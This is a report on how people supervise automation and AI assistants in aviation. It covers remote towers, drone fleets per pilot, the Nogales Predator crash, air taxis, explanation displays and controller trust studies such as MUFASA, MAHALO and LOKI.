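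Five interviews are too few to show what every controller needs, but the conclusion fits the task. A routine landing already has a standard procedure, so a learned model would add uncertainty without much benefit. Machine learning is more useful for recognising speech or finding objects in video, and fixed rules can then determine what happens next. The trial did not test those parts, because a person stood in for them. The staged obstacle was also one that DiTA detected, which is easier for the controller to handle than one it misses.

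### If the picture fails

A complete loss of video is at least easy to notice. When fog hides the runway, tower controllers already rely on radar and pilots' position reports, and handle fewer aircraft. A remote controller could do much the same after losing the video. A controller running two airports would have to slow traffic at the affected one while still running the other, so the centre needs a colleague who can take over one of them.

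A frozen picture is dangerous because the runway would still look empty after an aircraft or vehicle had entered it. Detection software that uses the same video would miss it too, so the software can't back up the cameras, however accurate it is when they work. The system needs a separate check that the images are live and a second source of positions, such as radar or aircraft transponders. A vehicle without a transponder might still be missing from both the video and the second source.

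An assistant such as DiTA should treat missing data as a sign that the runway may be blocked. Neither of DiTA's two scenarios included a camera failure. A further trial could freeze the picture at the quiet airport while the controller is occupied with the busy one, and mainly measure how long the controller takes to notice.

### Consent, exception or manual control?

The evidence is too thin to fix these boundaries permanently, but it supports a cautious starting point:

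| Task | Suitable arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering aircraft that are several minutes away | Exception | The controller still has to clear each aircraft, and there is time to reverse a change |
| Reordering aircraft about to use the runway | Consent | A missed change could leave people working to different plans |
| Handling a routine approach at a quiet airport | Consent to the whole plan, then exception for each step | The controller reviews the plan before getting busy |
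| Sending a flight to hold when the runway may be blocked | Exception | Waiting is usually safer than continuing |
| Clearing aircraft to enter the runway, take off or land | Manual | The controller can check the runway immediately beforehand |
| Stopping a take-off or ordering a go-around because of a prediction | Manual | A false warning can create a new hazard |

The software can warn of go-arounds and objects on the runway without approval, because warnings only supply information and the controller decides how to respond. Stopping an aircraft that has begun its take-off needs particular care, because it could run off the runway.

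The hardest case is an object that appears when an aircraft is ten seconds from landing. Passing the warning through the controller could use up the time the crew needs to climb away. Software that warned the crew directly would be faster, and Scientific American's article raises that possibility. But it would cause needless go-arounds and could contradict the controller, as the collision avoidance system did at Überlingen. Direct warnings are worth testing in a simulator, provided crews know beforehand whether to follow the software or the controller.

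## How many drones or air taxis can one person supervise?

A delivery drone has no pilot on board to talk to, and its operator often wants one person to supervise several drones at once. At Wing, Alphabet's drone delivery company, pilots in remote centres oversee flights across whole service areas. Wing says its software plans each route, checks the aircraft's health and flags problems, so an individual flight needs no human interaction.

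### What a remote pilot loses

A pilot on board can feel an engine start to vibrate, hear its note change and smell smoke. A remote pilot learns of these things only if a sensor measures them, the link carries the data and the display shows them clearly. The link also adds delay, and over a satellite a second or more can pass before the pilot sees the effect of a command. An aircraft flying at 220 knots covers more than 110 metres in that time. People who steer by hand with such a delay tend to over-correct.

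Designers therefore let onboard software steer the aircraft and give the pilot a few high-level commands. The FAA's *Exemption No. 18339D* (2023) describes the system at UPS Flight Forward, the parcel company's drone airline. Its drones fly preset routes that the crew cannot alter, but the pilot can order a drone to hold, reverse course, resume or make an emergency landing. If a fault takes a drone outside safe limits, it releases a parachute automatically.

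UPS also planned to replace human observers with a ground radar on some routes. When the radar predicts that another aircraft will come too close, the symbol on the pilot's display turns red, a voice repeats "warning", and the pilot must choose a manoeuvre. This is manageable with one drone per pilot, as UPS planned to start, but a pilot with ten drones could get two warnings at once.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that American drone companies have objected to rules that would limit the person in charge to high-level commands, because this would effectively rule out traditional hands-on control. The companies have a point, since four commands cover only the situations the designers foresaw. But a person who takes over one drone by hand has to neglect all the others, so manual control is a poor backup for someone supervising a large fleet.

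### The crash at Nogales

The display and controls can cause an accident, as they did in Arizona on 25 April 2006. A Predator B, a remotely piloted aircraft with a 66-foot wingspan, was patrolling the border at night for US Customs and Border Protection. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter from the American accident investigators to the border agency, describes what went wrong.

Two people ran the flight from nearly identical consoles. A pilot flew the aircraft from one, and a Border Patrol agent operated its camera from the other. Both consoles had the same levers, but what a lever did depended on whether the console was being used to fly the aircraft or operate the camera. On the console used for flying, one lever kept fuel flowing to the engine when pushed forward and cut it off in the middle position. On the camera console, the same lever adjusted the camera's iris, and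 operators usually left it in the middle.

During the flight, the pilot's console froze, so he switched control to the camera console, as the system allowed. He did not use the checklist, which told him to push that console's lever forward before switching. The lever was in a position that had held the camera's iris steady, but after the switch, that position shut off the engine's fuel.

The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The main display on the second console showed no engine data, because a camera operator doesn't need any. A lower screen normally listed faults, but it mixed them with other warnings and didn't sort them by urgency. The system also used the same tone for every fault. He could not tell whether the second console had frozen too.

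He then sent the aircraft onto its "lost-link" route, a loop it flies by itself when it loses contact with the ground. Without engine power, it descended until it was too low for the ground station's signal to reach. The aircraft had already switched off its satellite link and transponder to save battery power, so air traffic controllers could no longer track it. It crashed within 100 yards of a house, and nobody was hurt.

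The NTSB found that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to use the checklist, together with the absence of an instructor who should have been supervising him. Using the checklist would have prevented the crash. But in July 2004, a US Coast Guard crew had also cut off the fuel to a very similar aircraft while switching positions, and they restarted the engine. The Nogales pilot could probably have done the same if the console had made the fault obvious. A better design would block the transfer of control until the levers matched, and engineers proposed this after the crash.

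No AI was involved, and two people were looking after one aircraft. If one person had been supervising ten aircraft from the frozen console, all ten would have needed a new controller at the same time. The investigators also found that pilots did not know where the aircraft would first go on its lost-link route, and that it would follow the route until it ran out of fuel and crashed. A supervisor with a large fleet depends heavily on such automatic routes, so the routes must end somewhere safe and the supervisor must know them.

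The NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007), a summary of the investigation, recommends having a backup pilot readily available. Companies that assign many drones to one pilot are reducing the number of pilots per drone, so they need software or colleagues to provide that backup.

### Calculating fan-out

Fan-out is the number of vehicles one operator can supervise. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich introduced the measure for robots in 2003. Its simplest version uses only neglect time, which is how long an aircraft can safely fly without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to attend to it.

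Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a drone can fly alone for 300 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention. While it flies alone, the operator can attend to ten others (300 ÷ 30), for a total of 11 drones. One round of all 11 takes 330 seconds, after which the first drone needs attention again.

Suppose each intervention also involves 20 seconds of waiting, perhaps for video to load or for the drone to confirm a command. If the operator has to stay with that drone, each intervention takes 50 seconds and the fan-out falls to seven (300 ÷ 50 + 1). An operator who switches to another drone during the wait loses less time but has to remember what each one was doing. A faster link or a clearer display can therefore raise the limit as much as better flying software.

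These answers are upper limits because the formula assumes that the operator is busy every second and that the drones need help one after another. In practice, requests bunch together. If 11 drones need help at random moments, with the same average times, roughly four in five requests arrive while the operator is busy with another drone. With seven drones, about half still do.

In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel monitor and redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles. Participants performed significantly worse and had poorer situation awareness with 16. The researchers proposed that performance declines once operators are busy more than about 70% of the time. In the example without waiting, that would cut the limit from 11 drones to seven. Missiles have no passengers and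 do not need to land, so the 70% figure is only a starting point for drones.

### One aircraft in trouble

Suppose the operator is supervising the full 11 drones when one needs four minutes of undivided attention. Each of the other ten normally waits 300 seconds between visits, which is the longest it can safely fly alone. Because the emergency takes 240 seconds instead of the usual 30, all ten now wait 510 seconds, which is 210 seconds too long.

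To avoid this, the operator needs a smaller fleet. A four-minute emergency leaves only 60 of the 300 seconds, enough to check two other drones before the last one is due. The limit is therefore four drones, including the one with the emergency, and the operator must have been checking them more often than necessary before the emergency began.

| What the calculation allows for | Drones per operator |
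|---|---|
| 30 seconds per intervention, no spare time | 11 |
| 30 seconds per intervention and 20 seconds of waiting | 7 |
| 30 seconds per intervention, operator busy 70% of the time | 7 |
| 30 seconds per intervention and one four-minute emergency | 4 |
| 30 seconds per intervention, 20 seconds of waiting and one four-minute emergency | 3 |

A company can raise the number of drones one pilot can supervise by having someone else handle emergencies. UPS planned for a supervisor in its remote centre who could assist several pilots. The supervisor would need time to understand the problem, and the pilot would have to explain it while the other drones waited. A company could also design the other drones to hold or land by themselves when nobody attends to them, so they can safely be left for longer.

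Neither remedy is enough when a thunderstorm, a failed phone network or a faulty software update affects every drone at once. If all 11 need four minutes each, the last waits 40 minutes. Small delivery drones can't usually stay in the air that long, so each one has to reach a safe landing place without help. The operator then has to close the area, stop further launches and deal with any drone that could not land.

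### How much should an alert say?

At Nogales, the same tone signaled every fault. Describing every fault in full would also be a mistake, because a spoken alert takes time and a second problem may arise before it ends. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) tested whether an assistant could say less to people who already knew part of the message.

In one study, 120 people recruited online watched four simulated delivery drones. The analysis covered the 114 whose data met the quality criteria. The screen showed 24 changing numbers, such as each drone's battery charge and altitude, with no colours or highlighting. Each participant did 20 scenes of 17 seconds. In each scene, three or four numbers became critical and participants had to click on them. Beforehand, they were briefed on either most or only a few of the problems to come.

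Participants also heard one of two voice assistants. The standard one named each problem in full, in the order they arose, until it ran out of speaking time and could only beep. The other took the briefing into account. If a participant already expected the third drone's battery to run down, this assistant might say only "battery low" and use the time saved to warn about something else.

| Result | Full alerts, in order | Alerts adapted to the briefing |
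|---|---|---|
| All problems caught | 78.5% | 85.8% |
| Caught when the briefing covered most problems | 82.4% | 85.7% |
| Caught when the briefing covered few problems | 74.5% | 86.0% |
| Late problems that the assistant announced | 0% | 83.2% |
| Late problems caught | 47.3% | 89.5% |

The difference was significant overall and when the briefing covered few problems, but not when it covered most. Short alerts lasted 1.7 seconds on average and full ones 2.8. With short alerts, participants found a correct number about half a second sooner, measured from the start of the alert. They reached a correct number after 95.3% of short alerts and 97.9% of full ones. They did worse when a short alert could refer to several problems, catching only 73% of the possibilities when there were three.

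The adapted assistant chose different problems to report and also used shorter wording, so the experiment cannot show how much brevity helped. The adapted assistant's largest advantage was with late problems, which the standard assistant never reached. An assistant that skipped problems the person already knew about but named the rest in full might do nearly as well, and would be less ambiguous. That design is worth testing before anyone gives real supervisors vaguer alerts.

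The late problems also show how much participants relied on the voice. When they got at most a beep, they caught fewer than half of these problems, even though they were watching only four drones. A supervisor watching 50 would be far less likely to find a problem the assistant had missed.

Das and colleagues tested the assistant under easier conditions than real work would present. Every alert was true, and the assistant had an exact record of what each participant had read. In a control room, it would have to infer what a supervisor had noticed or remembered. If it inferred wrongly, "battery low" could send the supervisor to the wrong drone. The study also lasted about 40 minutes, too short to show complacency after months of correct alerts.

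Participants using the adapted assistant reacted better but did not remember the situation significantly better afterwards. Remembering the situation matters little if the supervisor only has to make a quick click, but it matters more if they then have to brief a colleague who is taking over the drone that has a problem.

The largest gap in the experiments is in how people handle emergencies. Das's participants only had to spot a problem, and never had to fix one while three other drones kept flying. Cummings and Guerlain's participants made decisions about redirecting missiles, not about landing a damaged aircraft safely. A company can't use either result to work out how many drones a person can supervise when one has a serious fault and the assistant misdiagnoses it.

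### What regulators allow

American companies have generally needed individual permission for each kind of operation. The limits vary widely, as do the conditions attached to them.

The FAA's *Finding of No Significant Impact/Record of Decision* covers a proposal to let each Wing pilot in Christiansburg, Virginia, supervise eight delivery drones instead of two. DroneXL's trade-press tracker, *Wing* (2026), dates the decision to December 2021. It is an environmental decision, so it is not evidence about workload. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver or Authorization* (2023) let a Wing pilot operate up to 50 drones, while its *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) allows up to ten for a pilot at Zipline, another delivery company.

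| Company and period | Drones per pilot | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| UPS Flight Forward, plan approved in 2023 | 1 at first | Paid delivery on preset routes, with observers or ground radar |
| Wing in Christiansburg, decision in 2021 | 8, up from 2 | Package delivery |
| Zipline, November 2025 to July 2027 | 10 | Observers; restricted areas; no paid delivery |
| Wing, May 2023 to May 2025 | 50 | Daylight; observers; restricted or sparsely populated areas |

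The highest number is therefore the least relevant to deliveries over a suburb. Wing's 50 drones had to fly where few people could be hurt, on routes planned so that one fault would not spread to other aircraft, and each had a "land now" function. Zipline must give every drone an independent system for ending its flight safely, and must stop operations if the satellite navigation signal is lost. These are sensible precautions against failures across the whole fleet, which no pilot could handle one drone at a time. But the waivers that set these conditions don't report test results, so they don't show how well a pilot copes when several drones fail together.

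Security companies have received similar permissions. Sunflower Labs announced that one pilot may operate six of its drones at once (*Startup Granted FAA Waiver*, Design Development Today).

#### The proposed American rule

A general rule may soon replace much of this case-by-case approval. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, which covers drones that fly beyond their operators' sight. According to the FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS*, the rule would introduce permits for lower-risk operations, including package delivery and farming, and certificates for higher-risk ones. The FAA had until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule, but the rule was still under government review on 3 December, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

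An operation under current waivers may involve a handful of simultaneous flights. AIN's *drone industry faces talent crunch* (2026) reports that the proposed rule could raise that to 100 or 200, with a coordinator who monitors the automation and intervenes when necessary. AIN warns that companies would also need enough technicians to keep the drones fit to fly. Maintenance would then take up some of the labour that automation saves in supervision.

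According to the fan-out formula, at 30 seconds per intervention, one coordinator could supervise 200 drones only if each drone flew for about 100 minutes between interventions. If a delivery flight lasts 20 minutes, at most one flight in five could need attention, and even then the coordinator would have no spare time. The coordinator would hardly be watching individual flights, and the job would be close to EASA's level 3A, where a person steps in only after an alert. This is plausible if the drones are very reliable.

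The coordinator could not look out for other aircraft either. The proposed rule would require some crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones, except near airports, in certain controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. But a pilot may struggle to see a small drone in time. Ryan reports that the FAA reopened this part of the proposal for comment in January 2026, and that the US Government Accountability Office later found gaps in the FAA's planning for preventing collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

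#### European practice

In the European Union, a delivery company normally needs an authorisation from a national aviation authority, based on a risk assessment of its particular operation, so the number of drones one person may supervise can differ by company or location. Sacra's *BVLOS Enables Scalable Drone Delivery*, which is investment research, cites a claim by the Irish company Manna that one operator can supervise up to 20 drones. This figure comes from Manna's description of its business model and is not a regulatory limit.

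#### What the safety record can show

Drone delivery is already large enough to produce useful evidence. DroneXL reports that Wing says it makes thousands of deliveries a day, and that each of its sites can house up to 24 aircraft. DroneXL's tracker lists one crash, in Kemah, Texas, in March 2026, in which a drone came down and burned but injured no one. DroneXL compiles the list from public reports and cautions that it is not an accident rate.

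Even a complete list of crashes would not be enough to set a ratio of drones to pilots. A company could avoid accidents because its drones rarely need help, because its pilots are good at helping, or because it has not yet had a bad storm at a busy time. Regulators could distinguish these explanations if companies reported how often pilots intervened, how long each intervention took and how many drones were waiting for help. Those reports would also replace the assumed 300 and 30 seconds with measured times.

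### Should an air taxi have a pilot?

A small drone can often protect people on the ground by landing in an empty field or releasing a parachute. An air taxi also has to protect the people inside it. Manufacturers disagree about whether air taxis should carry a pilot.

The American companies Joby Aviation and Archer Aviation have sought FAA certification for air taxis that carry a pilot and four passengers. Wisk Aero, also American, has pursued certification for an aircraft with no pilot on board and a supervisor on the ground. The Chinese company EHang was the first of these companies to have a pilotless design certified, when China's aviation regulator approved its two-seat EH216-S in October 2023. Certifying a design does not settle how many aircraft one person can supervise.

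#### A pilot with simpler controls

In a conventional helicopter, the pilot uses one lever to climb, a stick to tilt the rotor and pedals to turn the nose. Moving one control usually means adjusting the others. An electric air taxi may have six or more rotors, and no pilot could set the speed of each by hand. With simplified vehicle control, the pilot uses a stick to command a climb, a turn or a change of speed, and computers control the rotors.

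This makes flying easier to learn and leaves the pilot more attention for the weather, other traffic and the landing site. It also means the pilot can't switch off the computers and fly by hand. Bainbridge worried about operators whose manual skills had faded, but a pilot trained only on simplified controls would never have learned those skills. The flight computers therefore need enough independent backups to keep the aircraft controllable after any likely failure.

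#### A supervisor on the ground

Leaving out the pilot frees a seat and lets one person look after several aircraft. It also changes which failures are dangerous:

| Event | Pilot on board | Supervisor on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| The data link fails | The pilot continues the flight | The aircraft must finish the flight alone |
| The person in charge collapses | The aircraft must land itself | A colleague can take over |
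| A passenger falls ill | The pilot can see and talk to them | The supervisor relies on a camera and an intercom |
| Something unexpected blocks the landing pad | The pilot can look and choose another spot | The sensors must detect it |
| Two aircraft need help | Each has its own pilot | One may have to wait |

The ground supervisor has an advantage if someone collapses, which was one of the hardest problems for single-pilot airliners. The disadvantage is greatest when several aircraft need help at once. Suppose a landing site closes while five air taxis are heading there. Each has enough energy for ten more minutes, and the supervisor needs two minutes to arrange each diversion. The fifth receives its new destination just as its energy runs out. If the nearest alternative is four minutes away, the supervisor can save only the first three.

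More staff would help, but it would be better to reserve an alternative landing site for every air taxi before takeoff and let the aircraft fly there by itself if the first site closes. The supervisor could then concentrate on problems the plan did not cover, such as a passenger having a heart attack on one of the five aircraft. Unlike a pilot on board, that supervisor might also be the only person available to help the passengers on the other four.

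Starting with a pilot on board is therefore more cautious. It limits each person to one aircraft, and it lets a company record how often the pilot does something the automation could not. Those records would be direct evidence of what a ground supervisor would have to handle, but they would not show how well the supervisor could handle it remotely while overseeing other air taxis. The drone studies don't show this either, because they involved no passengers or real emergencies.

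### Managing the traffic over a city

Each company's supervisors look after their own fleet, but someone also has to coordinate the fleets. *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teams in Aviation* describes HAIKU's version of this coordinator as an executive manager of pilotless drones and "sky-taxi" traffic. Linköping University led the work on an assistant for the coordinator, with support from LFV, Sweden's air navigation service. The work built on two of the university's existing systems, UTM City and SOMA-AI.

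If a fire broke out in the city centre, the assistant could mark the smoke on the map, list the 40 flights due to pass through it and propose a new route for each. The coordinator could then approve the whole plan, change the priority of a medical delivery, or keep a corridor free for a rescue helicopter. Approving 40 routes at ten seconds each would take almost seven minutes, so it makes sense for the assistant to ask for approval of the whole plan and point out the few flights that need a separate decision.

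HAIKU's design method has six steps. The researchers analyse the tasks, set requirements for the human-AI team, and search systematically for ways the person or the AI could fail. They then run simulations with people, test training and readiness for service, and monitor the system in use. *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teams in Aviation* concentrates on the first three steps, so it describes the design more than how well people performed with it. The method also tracks small shifts in the person's responsibilities, which is useful here because a coordinator could gradually end up only approving the assistant's plans.

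Published findings on this assistant are scarce. CORDIS lists reports on two rounds of validation for HAIKU's prototypes, but its summaries include no results for the coordinator's assistant. It is therefore not yet clear whether the assistant reduces workload, lets one person manage more traffic or helps in an emergency.

Testing this assistant is harder than testing a cockpit assistant because no experienced coordinators exist. Researchers could recruit air traffic controllers and drone pilots, train them as coordinators, and have them manage the same traffic with and without the assistant. The fire would make a good scenario, particularly if the assistant left one flight out of its plan. The trial could measure how long the coordinator took to notice the omission and what happened to the other 39 flights in the meantime.

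## What must an assistant explain, and what must its users be trained to do?

A coordinator can notice that an assistant has left a flight out of its plan only if the display shows the omission. Designers often call for "transparency", which can mean showing what the system is doing, explaining why it proposes something, or showing how confident it is. For example, a cockpit assistant that recommends diverting to Hanover could show that it is comparing nine airports using weather data four minutes old, explain that Hanover has a long runway and a light crosswind, and state that it is 85% confident.

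Each of these helps with a different mistake. The status line could reveal old weather data. The reasons let a pilot object that the runway is longer than the aircraft needs, and the percentage suggests how carefully to check the recommendation. But none would have reminded the pilots in *Beyond Recommendations* that the software ignored other flights diverting to Hanover. A fourth line, "traffic at Hanover not considered", might have reminded them. A briefing had not been enough, so the reminder probably has to appear beside the recommendation.

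### Ten seconds to read

Engineers often examine a trained network by colouring the parts of an input image that most influenced its output. If this shows that a conflict detector reacts to the aircraft labels, they can retrain it. But a pilot needs to know whether to follow the advice now. *Operational explainability of AI* (Würfel, 2026) uses the term "operational explainability" for explanations that pilots can understand while carrying out their tasks on the flight deck.

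*Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, by Hurter, Degas and colleagues, tested three displays with 21 air traffic controllers, about half of them students. A search program proposed a solution to each conflict. The plain display showed only the new routes and the instructions to give. The heat map also showed the safe and dangerous areas the program had explored, and the storyboard showed the solution step by step, with an alternative and the last moment to act. Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic and then had 30 to 60 seconds to study the display.

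All the experienced controllers said they preferred the plain solution, mainly because it let them decide faster. Participants overall also understood it significantly better than the storyboard. The controllers found the fuller explanations slow even though they had at least 30 seconds, whereas a pilot may have only ten. They thought these explanations would be more useful in training, or in planning work with less time pressure. However, the results come from questionnaires, interviews and brain recordings, so they don't show which display led to the best decisions.

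Pilots in *Resilience Through Appropriation* would not trust a diversion tool blindly, but they also rejected having to judge how much to trust it while making a decision. An assistant could instead let them explore its reasoning during a quiet cruise and keep the emergency display short.

### When an explanation sells a wrong answer

Developers often judge an explanation by whether users accept more of the advice. To see why this is a poor measure, suppose an assistant makes 100 proposals, of which ten are wrong:

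| Explanation | Good proposals accepted | Wrong proposals accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 80 |
| Persuasive | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 90 |
| Revealing | 81 of 90 | 3 of 10 | 84 |

Users accept more proposals with the persuasive explanation than with the revealing one, but they also miss three times as many errors. A trial with only good proposals could not show this difference in errors.

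An explanation can be persuasive just because everything in it is true. Hanover did have a suitable runway and acceptable weather, so a pilot who checks those reasons trusts the choice more, even though the explanation left out the important reason.

Confidence figures also fail to reflect factors the software has no data on. Software without traffic data, for example, cannot lower its confidence because of traffic. The figures must also match how often the assistant is right, so proposals marked 90% should be correct about nine times in ten. High figures are hard to check. Even if an assistant marks 100 proposals as 99% certain and all of them are right, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. A pilot would also act much the same at 87% as at 91%, so a warning such as "few similar cases in training data" may be more useful than a precise number.

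### Advice that resembles the controller's own

Controllers often solve the same conflict in different ways. "Strategic conformance" is the degree to which an assistant's advice matches how its user would solve the problem. If advice looks familiar, the user may need less explanation.

The European project MUFASA tested this by presenting human solutions to controllers as automated advice. Sixteen experienced controllers first solved simulated conflicts by hand. About three weeks later they worked through the same traffic again, with the map rotated and the waypoints renamed to disguise it. This time they received advice they believed was automated. Half of it replayed the controller's own earlier solution, and the other half replayed a colleague's different but workable one.

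Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, reports that controllers accepted 75.0% of the advice that replayed their own solutions and 56.6% of the advice that replayed their colleagues'. They took an average of 4.9 seconds to respond to their own solutions and 5.9 seconds to respond to their colleagues'. Afterwards, they said they had not recognised the replays. All the aircraft flew at one altitude and the simulator ran at four times normal speed, so the difference between the two kinds of advice is more informative than the actual times.

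The controllers also accepted more advice in complex traffic (74.6%) than in simple traffic (57.0%). Westin suggests they may not have had time to evaluate it fully. If so, controllers can accept more advice just when they check it less carefully. All the advice was safe, so the experiment could not show whether controllers would also accept bad advice that looked like their own. Westin warns that they might, because a system that solves problems the way they do can gain their trust regardless of how reliable it is.

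#### Why would controllers reject themselves?

TU Delft's *MUFASA 2* reports that controllers rejected 61 of the 256 replays of their own solutions. To find out why, Westin, Borst and Hilburn studied 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*.

The trainees accepted 14 of 18 conforming proposals (77.8%) and 12 of the 18 others (66.7%), but the difference was not significant. They also found the reasoning behind a solution easier to follow with the more detailed of two displays, but did not accept more advice with it.

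The five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 proposals, whether these were labelled as coming from a human controller or from automation. In a questionnaire, some admitted accepting advice they disagreed with. If controllers did this in a control room, their approval would provide very little protection against bad advice, although people may be more compliant in a short simulation than with real aircraft.

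Controllers probably rejected the replays because their own solutions vary. Each of the 14 solved the same conflict in a recognisable style at least three times out of four, but that style might be only a habit of turning one aircraft behind the other. They were less consistent about which aircraft they turned, in which direction and by how much. An assistant that copied the exact heading a controller chose last month could therefore miss what that controller cares about.

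### The MAHALO simulations

MAHALO, a later European project, used machine learning to produce the advice. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report on simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, 32 of whom provided usable data. Each controller received advice based on their own past solutions, on the group's solutions, or on an optimiser that ignored controllers' preferences. The advice came with one of three levels of detail: a line showing the new heading, the line with a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, or both with a written explanation.

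The controllers' agreement with the advice depended on the site and the conflict:

| Conflict | Italy (18 controllers) | Sweden (14 controllers) |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks crossing at 68° | Agreed most with optimised advice | Agreed less with group advice than with the other two |
| Tracks crossing at 134° | No overall difference | Agreed least with optimised advice |

The optimisers differed between the two sites. In Italy the optimised advice aimed to keep the aircraft 6.6 or 7.7 nautical miles apart, depending on the conflict, and in Sweden 10.7 or 10.5. Controllers whose usual separation was closer to the advised distance generally responded better. The personal models were also weak. There was too little data to train one for each controller, so the researchers built them from patterns in six repetitions of each conflict, and most controllers had varied their solutions.

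More detailed explanations had no significant overall effect on any measure, and the trend was towards less acceptance of the advice. Westin and colleagues suggest that stating the intended distance makes it easier for controllers to see that they would have chosen a different one. If so, the explanation worked, because it helped controllers understand the advice better and gave them a reason to change it.

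The paper concludes that personalisation makes advice more acceptable, but the Italian result for the first conflict is evidence against this. The paper's suggestion of an adjustable separation margin is better supported. A controller could set the margin to eight miles, for example, and leave the rest to the optimiser. This would also make shift handovers easier, because the next controller can read a setting at a glance but would struggle with an assistant that had adapted to someone else's habits.

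### Showing the safe choices

Software can display all the solutions that would work instead of recommending one and explaining why. This "solution space" shows which headings, speeds or routes are safe and which would cause a conflict.

Take the two airliners from the earlier example, 62 nautical miles apart at 480 knots on tracks that cross at right angles. If one of them turns now by an angle θ, and both then fly straight, the closest they will come is:

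Closest distance = 62 × sin(θ ÷ 2)

A turn of 5 degrees would leave the aircraft only 2.7 miles apart. A turn of 10 degrees would leave 5.4 miles, just above the five-mile minimum, and 15 degrees would leave 8.1. The display would therefore colour every heading within about 9 degrees of the current one red, on both sides. One controller could choose 10 degrees and another, who prefers a wider margin, could choose 15, without either having to reject the software's advice. Other traffic would add more red areas.

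The control centre in Maastricht put a display based on this idea into operation in 2024, according to Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026), in *Solution space path planning*. Existing displays mostly handle simple changes, such as a detour through one extra point. Zou and colleagues extend the idea to routes with several turns. Their program works as follows:

1. It lays a grid over the sector and finds every point that the aircraft can reach in a straight line without a conflict or too sharp a turn.
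2. It picks the most promising of these points, based on the flight time so far and an estimate of the time remaining.
3. It repeats the search from there until it reaches the exit.

The controller could in principle trace each leg of the route back to the safe area it came from. The fastest version took an average of 3.2 milliseconds per route in a Dutch sector, fast enough to recalculate while a controller drags an aircraft's route across the screen to test a change. A much slower version found a safe route in more cases. The program can also allow some delay to get wider separation, which would suit the differing preferences of controllers in MAHALO.

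No controllers took part in the study. Zou and colleagues distinguish between an algorithm whose steps people can inspect and one that people understand, and their work establishes only that the steps can be inspected. A solution space also shows only the dangers that the software has data on. An unreported storm would look like free airspace, so controllers would still have to compare the picture with what pilots tell them.

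### How UK controllers trust

Controllers already have ways of deciding how far to rely on people and equipment. For *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) observed work in two UK operations rooms and interviewed controllers. The paper is a short account of a larger study linked to Project Bluebird and omits the number of interviewees.

Trust in colleagues changes with experience. British controllers belong to "watches", groups that regularly work shifts together. They leave more unsaid with a colleague whose style they know well, and use shortcuts that get aircraft through the sector faster. They spell out their intentions and work more formally when a colleague is new or recently qualified.

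Trust in the institution gives controllers a minimum level of trust in colleagues they don't know. A controller can work safely with a stranger because the stranger has passed the same training and qualified on that sector.

Controllers trust tools more conditionally. They learn from experience and from each other which unusual cases a tool handles badly. They also draw on their understanding of how the tool works, compare it with other tools when in doubt, and follow their training never to rely on tools alone for a decision.

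An AI agent that controls traffic would be hard to fit into this arrangement. Controllers could learn its style as they learn a colleague's, but a software update might suddenly change it. A colleague can also see when a controller is overloaded and adapt, but an agent would do so only if designed to. Procter and Rouncefield argue that the agent's display should help controllers adjust their trust in real time. They did not test such a display, and their observations concern today's tools, so their paper is better evidence of what an agent would disrupt than of how to introduce one.

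### What LOKI built

DLR studied these questions in its LOKI project from April 2022 to March 2026. The project aimed to develop guidelines and prototypes with the people who would use them, according to Bruder, Schulze Kissing and colleagues (2024) in *LOKI*. The partners included the German and Austrian air traffic control companies, EASA and the international federation of controllers' associations.

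LOKI's "digital controller", DIRC, can do some tasks by itself and coordinate with the human controller over who does what. It does more than the support tools that DLR tested in 2023 with controllers working alone. In simulations, a person and DIRC together managed up to 25% more traffic than a sector's current maximum, according to DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026).

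In its announcement, DLR does not say how many controllers took part, what the comparison was or whether DIRC ever failed. Failure is the important case because, if DIRC stopped working at 125% of the limit, one person would suddenly have more traffic than the sector is allowed today. A control centre could use the extra capacity safely only if it had shown that the person could cope until colleagues reduced the flow.

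LOKI produced IPAS, a cockpit assistant that helps crews choose alternative routes and airports. In *User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios*, Ternus (2024) compared two groups given different amounts of explanation. The group given more detail did not find IPAS significantly more trustworthy, but in the second session it was more satisfied that it had enough information to trust the system appropriately. *Designing for Appropriate Trust in AI-Based Pilot Assistance* (Ternus, 2026) likewise concludes that greater transparency does not necessarily raise trust, but helps pilots judge whether their trust is appropriate. That is a better result than higher trust. The next step is to include wrong recommendations and count how many of them pilots reject.

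DLR also concluded that building users' trust requires not only good performance but also clear information about what the AI can and cannot do, suitable training, and the gradual introduction of new functions.

### Learning where the assistant fails

Users have little chance to learn an assistant's weaknesses during ordinary work. If the assistant makes one error in 1,000 proposals and a controller sees 20 proposals a shift, an error will come up about once in 50 shifts, and the controller may not notice it. A simulator session with ten staged errors would give the controller as many examples as 500 shifts of ordinary work.

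A training session should mix the assistant's errors with good advice, or trainees will learn to reject everything. Each error should have a cause they can look for, such as a storm missing from the data.

### Practising without it

Users need regular practice without the assistant to keep their skills from fading. UK controllers must work at least 14 hours a month to stay qualified on a sector, a rule that dates from when those hours meant controlling traffic. A person who supervised an agent for 14 hours might resolve no conflicts, so the hours should count only if the person controls the traffic. Procter and Rouncefield recommend continued hands-on controlling and rotation between roles. For pilots, practice should include choosing a diversion airport from the raw weather and fuel data, as well as flying by hand.

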